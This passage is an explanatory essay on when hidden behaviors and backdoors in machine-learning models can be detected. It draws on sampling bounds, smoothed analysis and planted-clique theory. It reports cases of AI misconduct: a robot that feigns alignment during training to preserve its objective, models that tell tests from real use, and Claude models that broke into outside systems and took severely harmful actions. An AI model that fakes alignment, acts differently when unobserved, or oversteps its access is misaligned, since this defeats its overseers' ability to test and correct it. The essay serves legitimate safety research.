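# Which randomness assumptions about how misbehavior arises make hidden behaviors detectable

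## Rare misbehavior and why detecting it needs an assumption about where it comes from

A hidden behavior is misbehavior that a trained machine-learning model shows only on inputs that are rare or absent in its training and testing. For example, a customer-service model might answer millions of questions properly but disclose account data whenever a message contains one odd string of characters. That string is a trigger, which is an input, or a feature of an input, on which the hidden behavior appears. An attacker may have planted the behavior, in which case security researchers call it a backdoor, or it may have arisen unintentionally from ordinary training. Unintended misbehavior will usually be rare, because training tends to correct whatever goes wrong often and leaves mostly what seldom or never came up.

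The misbehavior rate, written ε, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated reference distribution (such as the training data or a log of past user requests) triggers the hidden behavior. The rate depends on both the model and the distribution, so the same model can have a negligible rate on last year's requests and a high rate on next year's.

Detection can be static or runtime. A static detector examines the model, without any particular input, and decides whether it has a hidden behavior. A runtime detector also sees the model's current input and decides whether that input is a trigger. Runtime detection has the advantage that the trigger, if there is one, is available to examine. According to *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), detecting a backdoor before its trigger appears may be impossible.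 For many purposes, runtime detection is enough, because whoever recognizes the trigger can still stop the model from acting on it.

A detector can miss a hidden behavior, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging a clean model or a harmless input. When triggers are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose one query in 10 million is a trigger, and a runtime detector catches every trigger but also flags 1% of harmless queries. Over a billion queries, it catches 100 triggers and raises about 10 million false alarms, so only about one in 100,000 flagged queries is a real trigger. Estimates of ε can also be wrong in either direction. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low hides real failures, while one that is too high sends auditors to the wrong place.

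### Testing by sampling

The obvious way to look for misbehavior is to run the model on many inputs and check the outputs. If the model misbehaves at rate ε on the reference distribution and the test inputs are m independent draws from it, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − ε)^m, which is close to 1 − e^(−εm) for small ε. With a misbehavior rate of 1 in 10 million and a million test queries, εm is 0.1, so the chance of seeing a failure is about 10%. The other 90% of the time, the developer sees no failures and releases the model, which then fails about 100 times over the next billion queries.

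A million test queries is also far more than a typical evaluation uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

A clean test record is still evidence that ε is small. If ε were 3/m, the chance of seeing no failures in m tests would be about e^(−3), or 5%, so m clean tests support the claim that ε is below 3/m with 95% confidence. After a million clean tests, the expected number of failures in a billion queries could therefore still be up to 3,000. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one failure is expected in deployment, a developer would need about three times as many clean tests as the deployment will ever have queries.

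Jones and colleagues estimated, for each query in a small test, the probability that a sampled answer would show the bad behavior. They observed that the largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. By fitting a curve to the ten highest, they could forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. This works when there is a gradual range between harmless queries and bad ones. A trigger made of one arbitrary string would not affect the ten highest probabilities, so the forecast would miss it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution.

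Deliberately searching for inputs that cause misbehavior works better than waiting for them to turn up. But *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, stresses that the space of possible inputs is far too large to cover. The center hopes to do better with estimates computed from the model's weights.

### The symmetry argument

Sampling fails to detect rare misbehavior. Inspecting the model directly, including its weights, also fails without some assumption about where the misbehavior came from.

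An adversary picks two functions, f and g, that agree on every input except one, x*, and decides which is the intended model and which is the altered one. The detector receives x* and one of the two functions, chosen by a coin flip. If the detector raises the alarm on f with probability p and on g with probability q, it is right with probability ½(1 − p) + ½q when f is the intended model, and ½p + ½(1 − q) when g is. These two probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one of the two cases the detector does no better than guessing, and an adversary who knows the detector will choose that case. The sum is still 1 if the detector doesn't receive x*, as in static detection.

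Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that any workable theory of detection has to break this symmetry.

Auditors do know that the intended model is the one that keeps account data private, and where anybody can recognize the bad output on sight, runtime detection only requires reading outputs. The argument applies when the output does not reveal the problem, as with a line of code that contains a subtle security flaw, or advice that is bad for reasons the reader cannot check. The detector then has to find something wrong in how the model arrived at its answer, and it needs a reason to treat f and g differently. An assumption about where g came from can supply that reason. If g began as f and somebody then altered it at a single point, the alteration may have left traces, provided that whoever made it was not free to remove them.

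The symmetry argument is an information-theoretic limit, meaning that the evidence does not contain the answer and unlimited computing power would not help. A computational limit is weaker. The evidence determines the answer, but finding it would take infeasibly long, much as a large number determines its prime factors even though they are hard to find. Theorists call a problem tractable when some method solves it in time polynomial in the size of the problem, and they call a detector efficient when it runs within such a time. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant some behaviors that escape every efficient static inspection. For one class of networks, the barrier is information-theoretic. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed in *Statistically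 Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that tampered and honest models can be so close in distribution that even a detector with unlimited time does almost no better than guessing.

Both results concern a trainer who intends to hide something and has the skill to do it. The hardness can disappear when the misbehavior has a different origin. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors learned from corrupted training examples lack cryptographic protection once a defender has representative examples of the trigger. Obtaining those examples is a separate difficulty, and access to the weights does not remove it.

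### Where the failures fall

At the opposite extreme, failures are random over inputs, and every query has the same small chance ε of going wrong, regardless of its content or whether it comes from a test or real use. Testing then bounds nearly everything we care about, because the failure rate is the same in testing and deployment and failures are unrelated to the stakes. If a failure would be catastrophic on one query in a million, a billion queries include a thousand of these, and at a misbehavior rate of 1 in 10 million the expected number of catastrophes is 0.0001. The other failures, about 100 of them, would occur on ordinary queries, such as requests for recipes or homework help.

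If the model controls where it fails, all 100 failures can fall among the thousand dangerous cases, even with the same ε. The UK AISI alignment team made this point in a 2025 post on its research agenda. Learning theory can often guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, and in the standard treatment the remaining failures are spread according to the data distribution. The team said the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to control its failures strategically.

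Failures can also cluster without any strategy behind them. In 2026, after learning that some of its Claude models had broken into real outside systems, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training environments and other internal runs. It found four incidents, involving seven runs in all. That is about one run in 70 million, but this rate is close to meaningless because all four incidents came from cybersecurity exercises built by a single partner. In those exercises, the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. When Anthropic rebuilt a situation of this kind, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Audits before release had not anticipated the problem because they never included an exercise with that combination of cues. A tiny probability can rise a lot when the inputs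 change, which is the practical reason to worry about very small probabilities. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center gives the same reason in the talk *Low probability estimation*.

To place its failures deliberately, a model would have to tell tests from real use. Current models can do this fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 language models transcripts of both kinds and asked which was which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly picked test transcript as more test-like than a randomly picked real one, so guessing earns 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family outscored the older ones. The experiment measured how well models make the distinction when asked, not whether they consider it unprompted or act on it. But a model that misbehaved only when it was sure it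 was in real use would not need a high score, because a few unmistakably real inputs would be enough.

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models had. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model made such remarks so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own tests.

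### Deceptive alignment

Most of the theoretical work is motivated by the possibility that a model has a reason to pass its tests. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named this deceptive alignment: a model behaves well in training because it reasons that it is in training, and would act otherwise elsewhere. The paper's toy example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training is meant to make the robot go to corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B in as many of five rounds as possible. It knows that training can modify it only during the first two rounds. If it goes to B immediately, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three. The second strategy reaches B more often, so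 in training the robot behaves exactly like one whose objective is to reach A. Its misbehavior rate on the training distribution is zero, and the trigger for misbehavior is any reliable sign that training has ended.

Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Returning to ARC* that a capable model whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation. Training would then reward drift toward that goal instead of correcting it. He says today's systems focus on the task in front of them, so this is a forecast about more capable models.

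The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares a deceptive model to a backdoored one, and training to the attacker. The center acknowledges that an unrestricted attacker always wins, by the symmetry argument, and that any restriction that lets the detector win may not hold for real training. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, doesn't fit either kind of attacker well. It neither uses information about the detector nor optimizes to defeat it, and it doesn't choose at random which inputs the model fails on.

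### Who moves last

That leaves the assumptions in between, under which part of the process is adversarial and part is random. A worst-case assumption says that an adversary who knows the detector chooses the unknown part of the problem, while an average-case assumption says that it is drawn from a known probability distribution. For any mixture of the two, it helps to ask what is random, what is adversarial, and whether the adversary chooses before or after the random draw.

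Random testing shows why it matters whether the model or the test inputs are chosen first. Suppose a developer fixes a model and an auditor then draws a million test inputs at random. Even if the developer is malicious, a clean result bounds the misbehavior rate at about 3 in a million on that distribution, because the inputs were drawn after the model was fixed. If the auditor instead draws and publishes the inputs before the developer trains the model, the same result gives no useful bound, because the developer can train the model to behave well on exactly those inputs. A model that recognizes tests gets a similar advantage even without a leak, because it selects its behavior after seeing each input. A clean result then covers only inputs that look like tests.

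In the symmetry argument, the adversary makes every choice that matters, and the coin flip does not restrain it. Christiano and colleagues give the detector some chance by drawing the trigger at random after the adversary chooses the intended function and before it chooses the altered one. The adversary still moves last, but it must now hide the behavior behind a trigger it did not choose.

With real models, the order of moves can change later. An auditor who designs a detector after training moves last, but only until the developer starts using the detector's verdicts to train the next model.

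## Smoothed analysis and semi-random models in the theory of algorithms

Since the 1980s, theorists of algorithms have combined adversarial and random choices, mostly to explain why some methods work far better in practice than worst-case analysis predicts. This work produced two frameworks. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the instance (the problem the algorithm must solve), and random noise then alters it slightly. In a semi-random model, the instance is built from both random and adversarial choices, made in a stated order.

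### The simplex method

The simplex method for linear programming is the classic example of a gap between theory and practice. In a linear program, the goal is to find values of d variables that maximize a linear quantity, such as profit, subject to n linear constraints, such as limits on labor and materials. The constraints enclose a region with flat sides, and if there is a best solution, one lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig introduced in 1947, starts at a corner and repeatedly moves to a better neighboring corner until no neighbor is better. Often several neighbors are better, so the method uses a pivot rule to choose among them.

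In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a slightly deformed cube in d dimensions on which the method, using a standard pivot rule, visits all 2^d corners. With 50 variables, that is about 10^15 steps. Other researchers later found similar constructions for almost every deterministic pivot rule.

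Karl Heinz Borgwardt and others proved in the 1970s and 1980s that the method takes polynomial time on average when the constraints are random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, were not satisfied with this, because random linear programs look little like the ones people solve, and a good average over all of them proves nothing about any small neighborhood of instances. They proposed to measure the algorithm on slightly altered versions of every instance. If C(x) is the running time on instance x, the smoothed complexity is

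max over x of E_g[C(x + σ‖x‖g)],

where g is a list of independent Gaussian random numbers, ‖x‖ is the magnitude of the instance, and σ sets the relative size of the noise. The maximum is the adversary's move, and the expectation averages over the noise that follows it. With σ at zero, the formula gives the worst case. When σ is so large that the noise swamps the original instance, it gives the average case. The name comes from picturing the running time as a landscape over all instances. In a follow-up also titled *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, Spielman and Teng describe smoothed complexity as the highest peak left after blurring that landscape with a small Gaussian.

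Spielman and Teng proved that a simplex method using the shadow-vertex pivot rule has smoothed complexity polynomial in d, n and 1/σ. Their bound was of order σ^(−30) d^55 n^86, and at a noise level of 1% the first factor alone is 10^60. Later work lowered the bound, and Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, proved a bound on the number of steps that grows only as σ^(−1/2), which is 10 at the same noise level. They also proved that no simplex method can improve on that exponent, by constructing instances that still require about σ^(−1/2) steps after the noise is added.

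The noise cannot be arbitrarily small. Spielman and Teng point out that the known bad instances remain bad under noise that shrinks exponentially with the size of the problem. A running time polynomial in log(1/σ) would cover even that noise, but they considered this too much to ask for because it would be nearly a worst-case guarantee.

### Why noise removes the bad instances

The shadow-vertex rule uses two objectives, the one we want to maximize and another that the starting corner already maximizes. Projecting the region onto the plane spanned by these objectives gives a shadow, which is a polygon when the region is bounded. The method follows the shadow's boundary from one optimum to the other, so it takes at most as many steps as the shadow has corners.

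The turns at the corners of a convex polygon add up to 360 degrees, so if every corner turned by at least one degree, there could be at most 360 corners. A shadow with exponentially many corners must therefore consist mostly of nearly flat ones, which requires a very precise alignment of the constraints. Independent noise in the constraints will probably destroy this alignment.

Spielman and Teng give this intuition, but much of their proof deals with a dependence it leaves out. The bound on the number of corners requires a plane chosen independently of the noise, but the algorithm is given only the noisy problem, so the plane it picks depends on the noise. Spielman and Teng handled this by treating the noise as two successive perturbations, the second much smaller. They showed that the second perturbation barely moves the plane, then used its randomness to bound the number of corners. Bach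 and Huiberts have the algorithm draw one of the two objectives at random. This makes a bad alignment between the plane and the region improbable without using any of the noise in the data, which accounts for much of their improvement.

Noise must also be independent of the adversary's choice. An adversary who could see the noise before choosing the instance could subtract it from a bad instance and submit the result. Adding the noise would then restore the bad instance, and the smoothed guarantee would fail. Coins that the algorithm tosses itself are safer, provided the adversary has to commit to an instance before the toss. Researchers have since applied smoothed analysis to learning neural networks, with noise in the weights or inputs, and the same condition applies.

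### Whether real instances contain such noise

Spielman and Teng argued that an algorithm with low smoothed complexity should work well in practice because most real problems come from noisy data. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), Bach, Black, Huiberts and colleagues dispute this argument for linear programs, though they regard the smoothed-analysis theorems as a breakthrough.

In real linear programs, typically less than 0.1% of the entries are nonzero, because each constraint involves only a few of the variables. Gaussian noise turns every zero into a small nonzero number, so the perturbed program has zero probability of being sparse. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the programs people solve or the known bad ones, since both kinds are sparse. Spielman and Teng had noticed this and suggested adding noise only to the nonzero entries. Bach and colleagues reply that this doesn't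 solve the problem in general. On Klee and Minty's cube, Bland's pivot rule still takes exponentially many steps after constant-size noise is added to all the nonzero entries, because the construction doesn't depend on their exact values.

The assumption that noise is independent is a separate problem. Bach and colleagues cite a constraint from a benchmark program called PILOT4, with coefficients such as 15.79081 and 8.598819 that look like arbitrary measurements. Changing each of these coefficients independently by as little as 0.1% makes the original solution violate the constraint by 150% on average. The coefficients are evidently related in ways that can't be seen on inspection, and independent noise destroys those relations. Smoothed analysis also predicts better performance with more noise, but manuals for real solvers advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible.

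The theorem is still true despite these objections, but they weaken the explanation it was supposed to provide. If some process adds independent noise to each entry, the guarantee holds. Otherwise, the theorem shows only that bad instances are isolated among dense, unstructured ones, and whether real instances avoid the bad ones is an open empirical question.

Bach and colleagues prefer to base their assumptions on observation, so they first read textbooks, solver manuals and source code, and interviewed developers. Their polynomial-time guarantee relies partly on features of the software. These include small perturbations that the software is programmed to make to the bounds in the constraints, so the noise in the analysis also occurs in practice.

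### Planted cliques

Smoothed analysis adds a little noise to every part of the input, whereas semi-random models often make a much larger part random and let an adversary choose the rest. In 1995, Avrim Blum and Joel Spencer studied an early example, the problem of coloring the points of a network with k colors so that no link joins two points of the same color. An adversary designs a network that has such a coloring, some of the adversary's decisions about which links to include are then reversed at random, and Blum and Spencer's algorithm finds a coloring in polynomial time. Feige's *Introduction to Semi-Random Models* presents these models as a bridge between worst-case assumptions, which are often too pessimistic, and purely random ones, which might be too optimistic.

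The planted clique problem shows most clearly what each kind of randomness makes possible. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by an edge, just as some pairs of people in a group are friends. A clique is a set of vertices in which every pair has an edge. To construct the problem, we start with a million vertices and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide whether it gets an edge. We then pick k vertices at random and add every missing edge among them. The resulting clique is a planted structure, meaning a pattern placed in an otherwise random object. The detection problem is to tell such a graph from one with no planted clique, and the recovery problem is to identify the planted clique's vertices.

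Large cliques almost never arise by chance. A given set of 40 vertices contains 780 pairs, each joined with probability 1/2, so it forms a clique with probability 2^(−780). A million vertices contain about 2^638 such sets, so the expected number of 40-vertex cliques is about 2^(−142). A clique of 40 is therefore strong evidence of planting. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) puts the limit for cliques that arise by chance at about 2 log₂ n vertices in a graph with n vertices, which is 40 here. But 2^638 is about 10^192, which is too many sets to check, and even the most efficient exhaustive searches take more than polynomial time.

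Efficient methods look for side effects of the clique. The crudest method counts all the edges. A random graph with a million vertices has about 250 billion edges, with a standard deviation of about 354,000. A planted clique of 3,000 vertices contains about 4.5 million pairs, half of which would have had an edge anyway, so it adds about 2.25 million edges, more than six standard deviations. A clique of 1,000 vertices adds only about 250,000, well within ordinary variation.

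One can find the members by counting the edges at each vertex, called its degree. An ordinary vertex has a degree of about 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. A member of a k-vertex clique gains about k/2 edges. If k is 10,000, the gain is 5,000, or ten standard deviations. The highest degree among a million ordinary vertices is typically about five standard deviations above their average, and the lowest among the 10,000 members is about six above it. Taking the 10,000 vertices of highest degree therefore recovers the whole clique more than 99% of the time. If k is 1,000, the gain is only one standard deviation, too small for the members' degrees to stand out. For a graph with n vertices, Kunisky and Mao state that this method requires k to be at least a constant times √(n log n).

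A somewhat better method uses the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which measures how strongly the matrix can stretch a vector. The matrix has a row and a column for every vertex, with +1 where there is an edge and −1 where there is none. For a random graph, its largest eigenvalue is about 2√n, or 2,000. A clique appears in the matrix as a block of +1s. The method starts to work when the clique's size k passes about √n, or 1,000 vertices, because the clique then raises the largest eigenvalue to about k + n/k. For a clique of 2,000 vertices, that is 2,500, clearly above the 2,000 expected from a random graph.

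More elaborate methods can go below 1,000, but they take longer. Kunisky and Mao mention one that finds cliques of about 0.61√n vertices in close to n² time. Their own algorithms reach 0.076√n in about n^4.2, where earlier methods needed n^5. These guarantees are for very large n, but if we apply them to a million vertices, finding a clique of 607 takes about 10^12 steps and finding one of 76 takes about 10^25. Each halving of the clique size raises the exponent of n by nearly one. No known method runs in polynomial time if the clique becomes a vanishing fraction of √n as the graph grows, and theorists widely conjecture that none exists.

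So if a clique has well over 40 vertices but well under 1,000, the graph contains evidence that it was planted, but no practical method will find it. The background and the clique's location are both random, with no adversary involved, and the detector is given both distributions exactly. Detection can therefore be intractable even when everything is random, if the planted structure is faint enough.

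The random location matters less in this problem than one might expect. As Kunisky and Mao note, a randomized algorithm can first shuffle the vertex labels, which makes a location chosen by an adversary as good as random. This works because the vertices of the random background are all statistically alike. If the background has its own structure, shuffling the labels preserves it, and an adversary can still choose a good hiding place within it.

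### An adversary who only helps

The methods above all rely on some statistical side effect of planting, which an adversary could tamper with. The mildest such adversary is a monotone adversary, who may only make changes that seem to make the problem easier. For cliques, this adversary sees the finished graph and may delete any edges except those inside the planted clique. Deletions can break up other cliques but cannot create new ones, and the planted clique stays intact.

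Counting degrees fails against this adversary. With a clique of 10,000, each member has about 5,000 more edges than an outsider. The adversary can delete 5,000 edges between each member and the outsiders, which makes the members' degrees ordinary, while each outsider loses only about 50 edges. This takes 50 million deletions out of 250 billion edges, or 0.02%. With a few more deletions, the members would have the lowest degrees in the graph, and a method that picked the vertices with the highest degrees would select only outsiders. The adversary may also delete edges from a graph with no planted clique, so the total number of edges is no evidence of planting either.

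The eigenvalue test, by contrast, gives a false positive. Suppose there is no planted clique, and the adversary splits the vertices into two halves and deletes every edge between them. The table now has two large blocks of −1s, which raise its largest eigenvalue from about 2,000 to about 500,000. The test therefore indicates a planted clique, even though the graph's largest clique has fewer than 40 vertices.

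Uriel Feige and Robert Krauthgamer showed in 2000 that semidefinite programming still works against this adversary. A semidefinite program is like a linear program, but its unknown is a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. For cliques, it amounts to a small change in the eigenvalue test. The matrix still has +1 for every edge and on the diagonal, but the entries for missing edges are left blank, and the program fills them with whatever numbers make the largest eigenvalue as small as possible. We call the resulting largest eigenvalue the value of the graph.

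If the graph contains a clique of k vertices, the block for that clique consists entirely of +1s, so the value is at least k however the program fills in the blanks elsewhere. If the graph is purely random, putting −1 in every blank gives about 2,000, so the value is at most about 2,000. When the adversary deletes an edge, a fixed entry becomes blank, which gives the program one more number to choose and so cannot raise the value. The value therefore stays at or below about 2,000 for a graph without a planted clique, whatever edges are deleted, and at or above 3,000 for a graph with a clique of 3,000 vertices. Feige and Krauthgamer also recovered the clique itself, provided it has at least some constant times √n vertices.

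The eigenvalue test counts each missing edge as evidence, on the assumption that edges are missing at random. The semidefinite program relies only on the edges that are present, and the monotone adversary cannot add edges.

### Stronger adversaries and the order of moves

Feige and Joe Kilian gave the adversary much more freedom. In their model, as *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* (Buhai, Kothari and Steurer, 2022) describes it, a graph is first drawn at random and a clique is planted in it at random. The adversary can then add or delete any edges among the vertices outside the clique, and delete any edges between those vertices and the clique. It cannot change the clique itself or add edges between the clique and the other vertices.

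In this model the adversary can build decoys by creating other cliques of the same size among the vertices outside the planted one. No algorithm can distinguish the planted clique from these decoys, so at best it can return a short list that includes the planted one. The algorithms of Buhai and colleagues do this with high probability in polynomial time for clique sizes k approaching √n, and their list has about n/k entries. For a clique of 10,000 vertices in a graph of a million, that is about 100 candidates. If someone can check the candidates by other means, the list is nearly as useful as a single answer.

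The decoys and deletions also raise the information-theoretic limit, which is the smallest clique that unlimited computing power could find. In the purely random problem, an exhaustive search could find a clique of 40. In the semi-random problem, according to Buhai and colleagues, the limit is about √n, because the adversary has destroyed the evidence that the search would have used. The computational limit has hardly moved, so the wide range of sizes between the two limits has closed.

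Bressan and d'Orsi (2025) studied a model that reverses the order of moves, so the adversary draws the whole graph before a clique is added on a random set of vertices. The clique contains a fixed fraction c of all n vertices, and the only restriction on the adversary is that no vertex may have edges to nearly all the others. If the original graph gives each vertex edges to at most half the others, each member of the clique gains at least about cn/2 edges, because it now has an edge to every other member. In a graph of a million vertices with a clique of 100,000, each member gains at least about 50,000 edges.

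Bressan and d'Orsi proved that degrees still carry enough information about the clique, although just picking the highest-degree vertices doesn't work because the original degrees may vary widely. Their simple deterministic algorithm runs in almost linear time and recovers a clique that is smaller than the planted one but still a fixed fraction of the graph.

An adversary who chose the graph after seeing the clique could add edges to vertices outside it until the gain no longer showed. If the adversary chooses both the graph and the clique, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a clique containing any fixed fraction of the vertices, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing hypothesis about the difficulty of approximation. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reported in October that three computer scientists had rushed out a milestone result on the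 conjecture amid rumors of an AI proof. A proof would strengthen the contrast, because the worst-case problem would then be hard whenever P ≠ NP, while the problem is easy when the clique's location is chosen at random after the graph is fixed.

The amount of randomness in a model is thus a poor guide to how hard the problem is. Bressan and d'Orsi's model has far less randomness than Feige and Kilian's, which uses half a trillion random coin flips, but counting edges solves it because no adversary can react to the one random choice that matters.

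### Proving that nothing is there

Failing to find a planted clique doesn't prove that there is none, but an algorithm can sometimes certify its absence. The eigenvalue test already does this. In every graph, however it arose, a clique of k vertices forces the largest eigenvalue to be at least about k. If the largest eigenvalue is 2,000, the graph has no clique of more than about 2,000 vertices. This one calculation rules out all larger cliques, even though there are far too many sets of vertices to check individually.

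The certificate is loose, because the largest clique in a random graph of a million vertices has only about 33 vertices, but it is never wrong. Randomness affects how often the calculation gives a useful number, and the most an adversary can do is make the result useless.

Theorists call the general task refutation and study it mostly on constraint satisfaction problems. In the best-known kind, 3-SAT, there are n true-or-false variables, and each constraint rules out one of the eight ways to set three of them. *Algorithms and Certificates for Boolean CSP Refutation* (Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar, 2021) defines a refutation algorithm as one that outputs an upper bound on the fraction of constraints that any assignment can satisfy. The bound must be correct for every instance, so a bound below 1 proves that no assignment satisfies all the constraints.

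Three models differ in how the instance is produced. In a random instance, both the variables in each constraint and the combination of values that the constraint forbids are chosen at random. In a semi-random instance, an adversary picks the variables, but the forbidden combinations are random. In a smoothed instance, the adversary picks both, and then each entry of each forbidden combination is flipped with some small probability, such as 10%.

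Even this small amount of noise destroys all solutions if there are enough constraints. For any assignment fixed in advance, the noise has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of turning a given constraint into one that the assignment violates, however the adversary designed the constraint. The assignment therefore satisfies all m constraints with probability at most 0.999^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is at most 2^n × 0.999^m, which falls below 1 once m exceeds about 693n. The argument works only if the noise is independent of the adversary's choices, for the same reason as in linear programming.

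Knowing that a typical noisy instance has no solution doesn't prove that a particular instance has none. For random 3-SAT with n = 1 million variables, a similar count shows that solutions become unlikely above about 5.2 million constraints. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, short proofs that there is no solution are known to exist from about n^1.4 constraints, or 250 million, and known efficient algorithms find such proofs from about n^1.5, or a billion. Between 5.2 million and roughly a billion constraints, an instance almost certainly has no solution, but no known efficient algorithm can prove it.

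For refutation, a little independent noise in the right place is almost as useful as full randomness, even though the adversary designs nearly everything in a smoothed instance. Feige showed in 2007 that methods for refuting random 3-SAT carry over to smoothed instances. Guruswami and colleagues extended this to constraints of any fixed size and form in a paper subtitled "Smoothed is no harder than Random". The short proofs also exist for smoothed 3-SAT once there are about n^1.4 constraints.

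Proving that a model has no trigger has the same form as refutation. The variables are the bits of the input, and the constraints require each unit of the network to take the value determined by its weights and the final output to be bad. A trigger is a solution, and testing on random inputs corresponds to trying random assignments. A proof that no trigger exists must rule out every input, just as a refutation must rule out every assignment. A method with the same one-sided guarantee might often be inconclusive, but it would never certify a model as trigger-free if it had a trigger.

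The analogy between refuting a smoothed instance and auditing a network fails in three ways. First, every constraint in a smoothed instance gets its own independent noise, whereas the constraints that describe a network come from weights that training has adjusted together, and nothing perturbs them afterwards. Second, refutation works only when there are far more constraints than any assignment could satisfy together. A large network probably misbehaves on some strange input, so the claim that it never does would usually be false, and an auditor needs a bound on the misbehavior rate ε instead. A refutation algorithm bounds how well the best single assignment can do, which doesn't usefully limit the number of solutions once there is at least one. Third, the constraints have to define bad output precisely, which is impossible where nobody can recognize it.

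### Whether planted clique is still hard

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems overturned several conjectures about which problems are hard. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) lists them, including the standard hypotheses about finding three numbers that sum to zero and about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The paper also refutes a hypothesis about cliques in hypergraphs, where an edge joins three or more vertices. That result is almost entirely due to AI.

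The planted clique conjecture is not on the list, and nobody appears to have refuted it by early December 2026. In September, Kunisky and Mao still described the problem as widely believed to be hard. In October, *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) derived limits on finding several planted cliques at once from a related conjecture about what low-degree polynomials can detect.

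The evidence for hardness consists mainly of proofs that certain families of algorithms fail. Kunisky and Mao cite such results for a standard random-walk method, algorithms that access the data only through averages, low-degree polynomials, and a hierarchy of increasingly powerful semidefinite programs. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024), in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent*, add that most versions of the conjecture are equivalent, including versions about detection and about recovery. Many researchers trying to refute different versions have therefore in effect been working on the same problem, and refuting one version would refute most of the others.

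The barriers to solving planted clique apply to families of algorithms, and Fischer's result is a reason to trust this kind of evidence somewhat less. Two theorems had seemed to rule out a faster algebraic method for hypergraph cliques, each by showing that a broad family of algorithms could not beat exhaustive search. Fischer's algorithm belongs to neither family because it splits the calculation into many pieces and evaluates different pieces in different orders.

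The refuted hypotheses, however, made much finer claims about running time than the planted clique hypothesis does. For hypergraphs with three vertices to an edge, Fischer's algorithm finds a four-vertex clique in time n^3.99999, where exhaustive search takes n^4. The new algorithm for 3-SAT is faster than exponential but nowhere near polynomial. In his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow stresses that the 3-SAT algorithm gives nothing new for other hard problems such as the traveling salesman, and that statements once derived from the exponential time hypothesis may still be true. Refuting the planted clique hypothesis would require a polynomial-time method for finding cliques far smaller than √n, and nothing published this autumn comes close to one.

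Even if someone found such a method, other random problems might still be hard. Cryptography depends on such problems, because encryption keys are chosen at random and breaking the system must be infeasible for nearly every key. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed rely on assumptions of this kind, not on the hardness of planted clique.

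## A trigger chosen at random, with everything else chosen by an adversary

In Bressan and d'Orsi's version of planted clique, one random choice that nobody could react to made the problem easy. Randomness gives the detector of a hidden behavior less help in the game that Christiano and colleagues published at the ITCS conference in 2025. Only the trigger is random, and an attacker who chooses everything else can react to it.

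### The rules of the game

The models in this game are functions that take n bits and output 0 or 1. They all belong to one class, such as the functions that networks of a given design can compute. The attacker knows the defender's method, and an imaginary referee makes the random choices.

1. The attacker picks a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* from D.
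3. The attacker sees x* and picks an altered function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but the probability that it differs from f on a random input from D can be at most ε.
4. The referee flips a coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.

The defender sees the full description of the function, can draw more inputs from D, knows ε, and must decide whether the input is a trigger. If the attacker has failed to find a valid f*, the defender wins whenever the coin selects f*. Since x and x* come from the same distribution, the defender cannot tell from the input alone whether it is a trigger, and has to find something odd in how the function behaves on that input.

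*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that the defender's task is harder in this game, where the attacker chooses the distribution D, than in one where the distribution is fixed in advance.

### Why the trigger comes second

Christiano and colleagues justify the order of moves with a simple class of functions, each of which outputs 1 on exactly one n-bit string and 0 on all others. Inputs are uniformly random.

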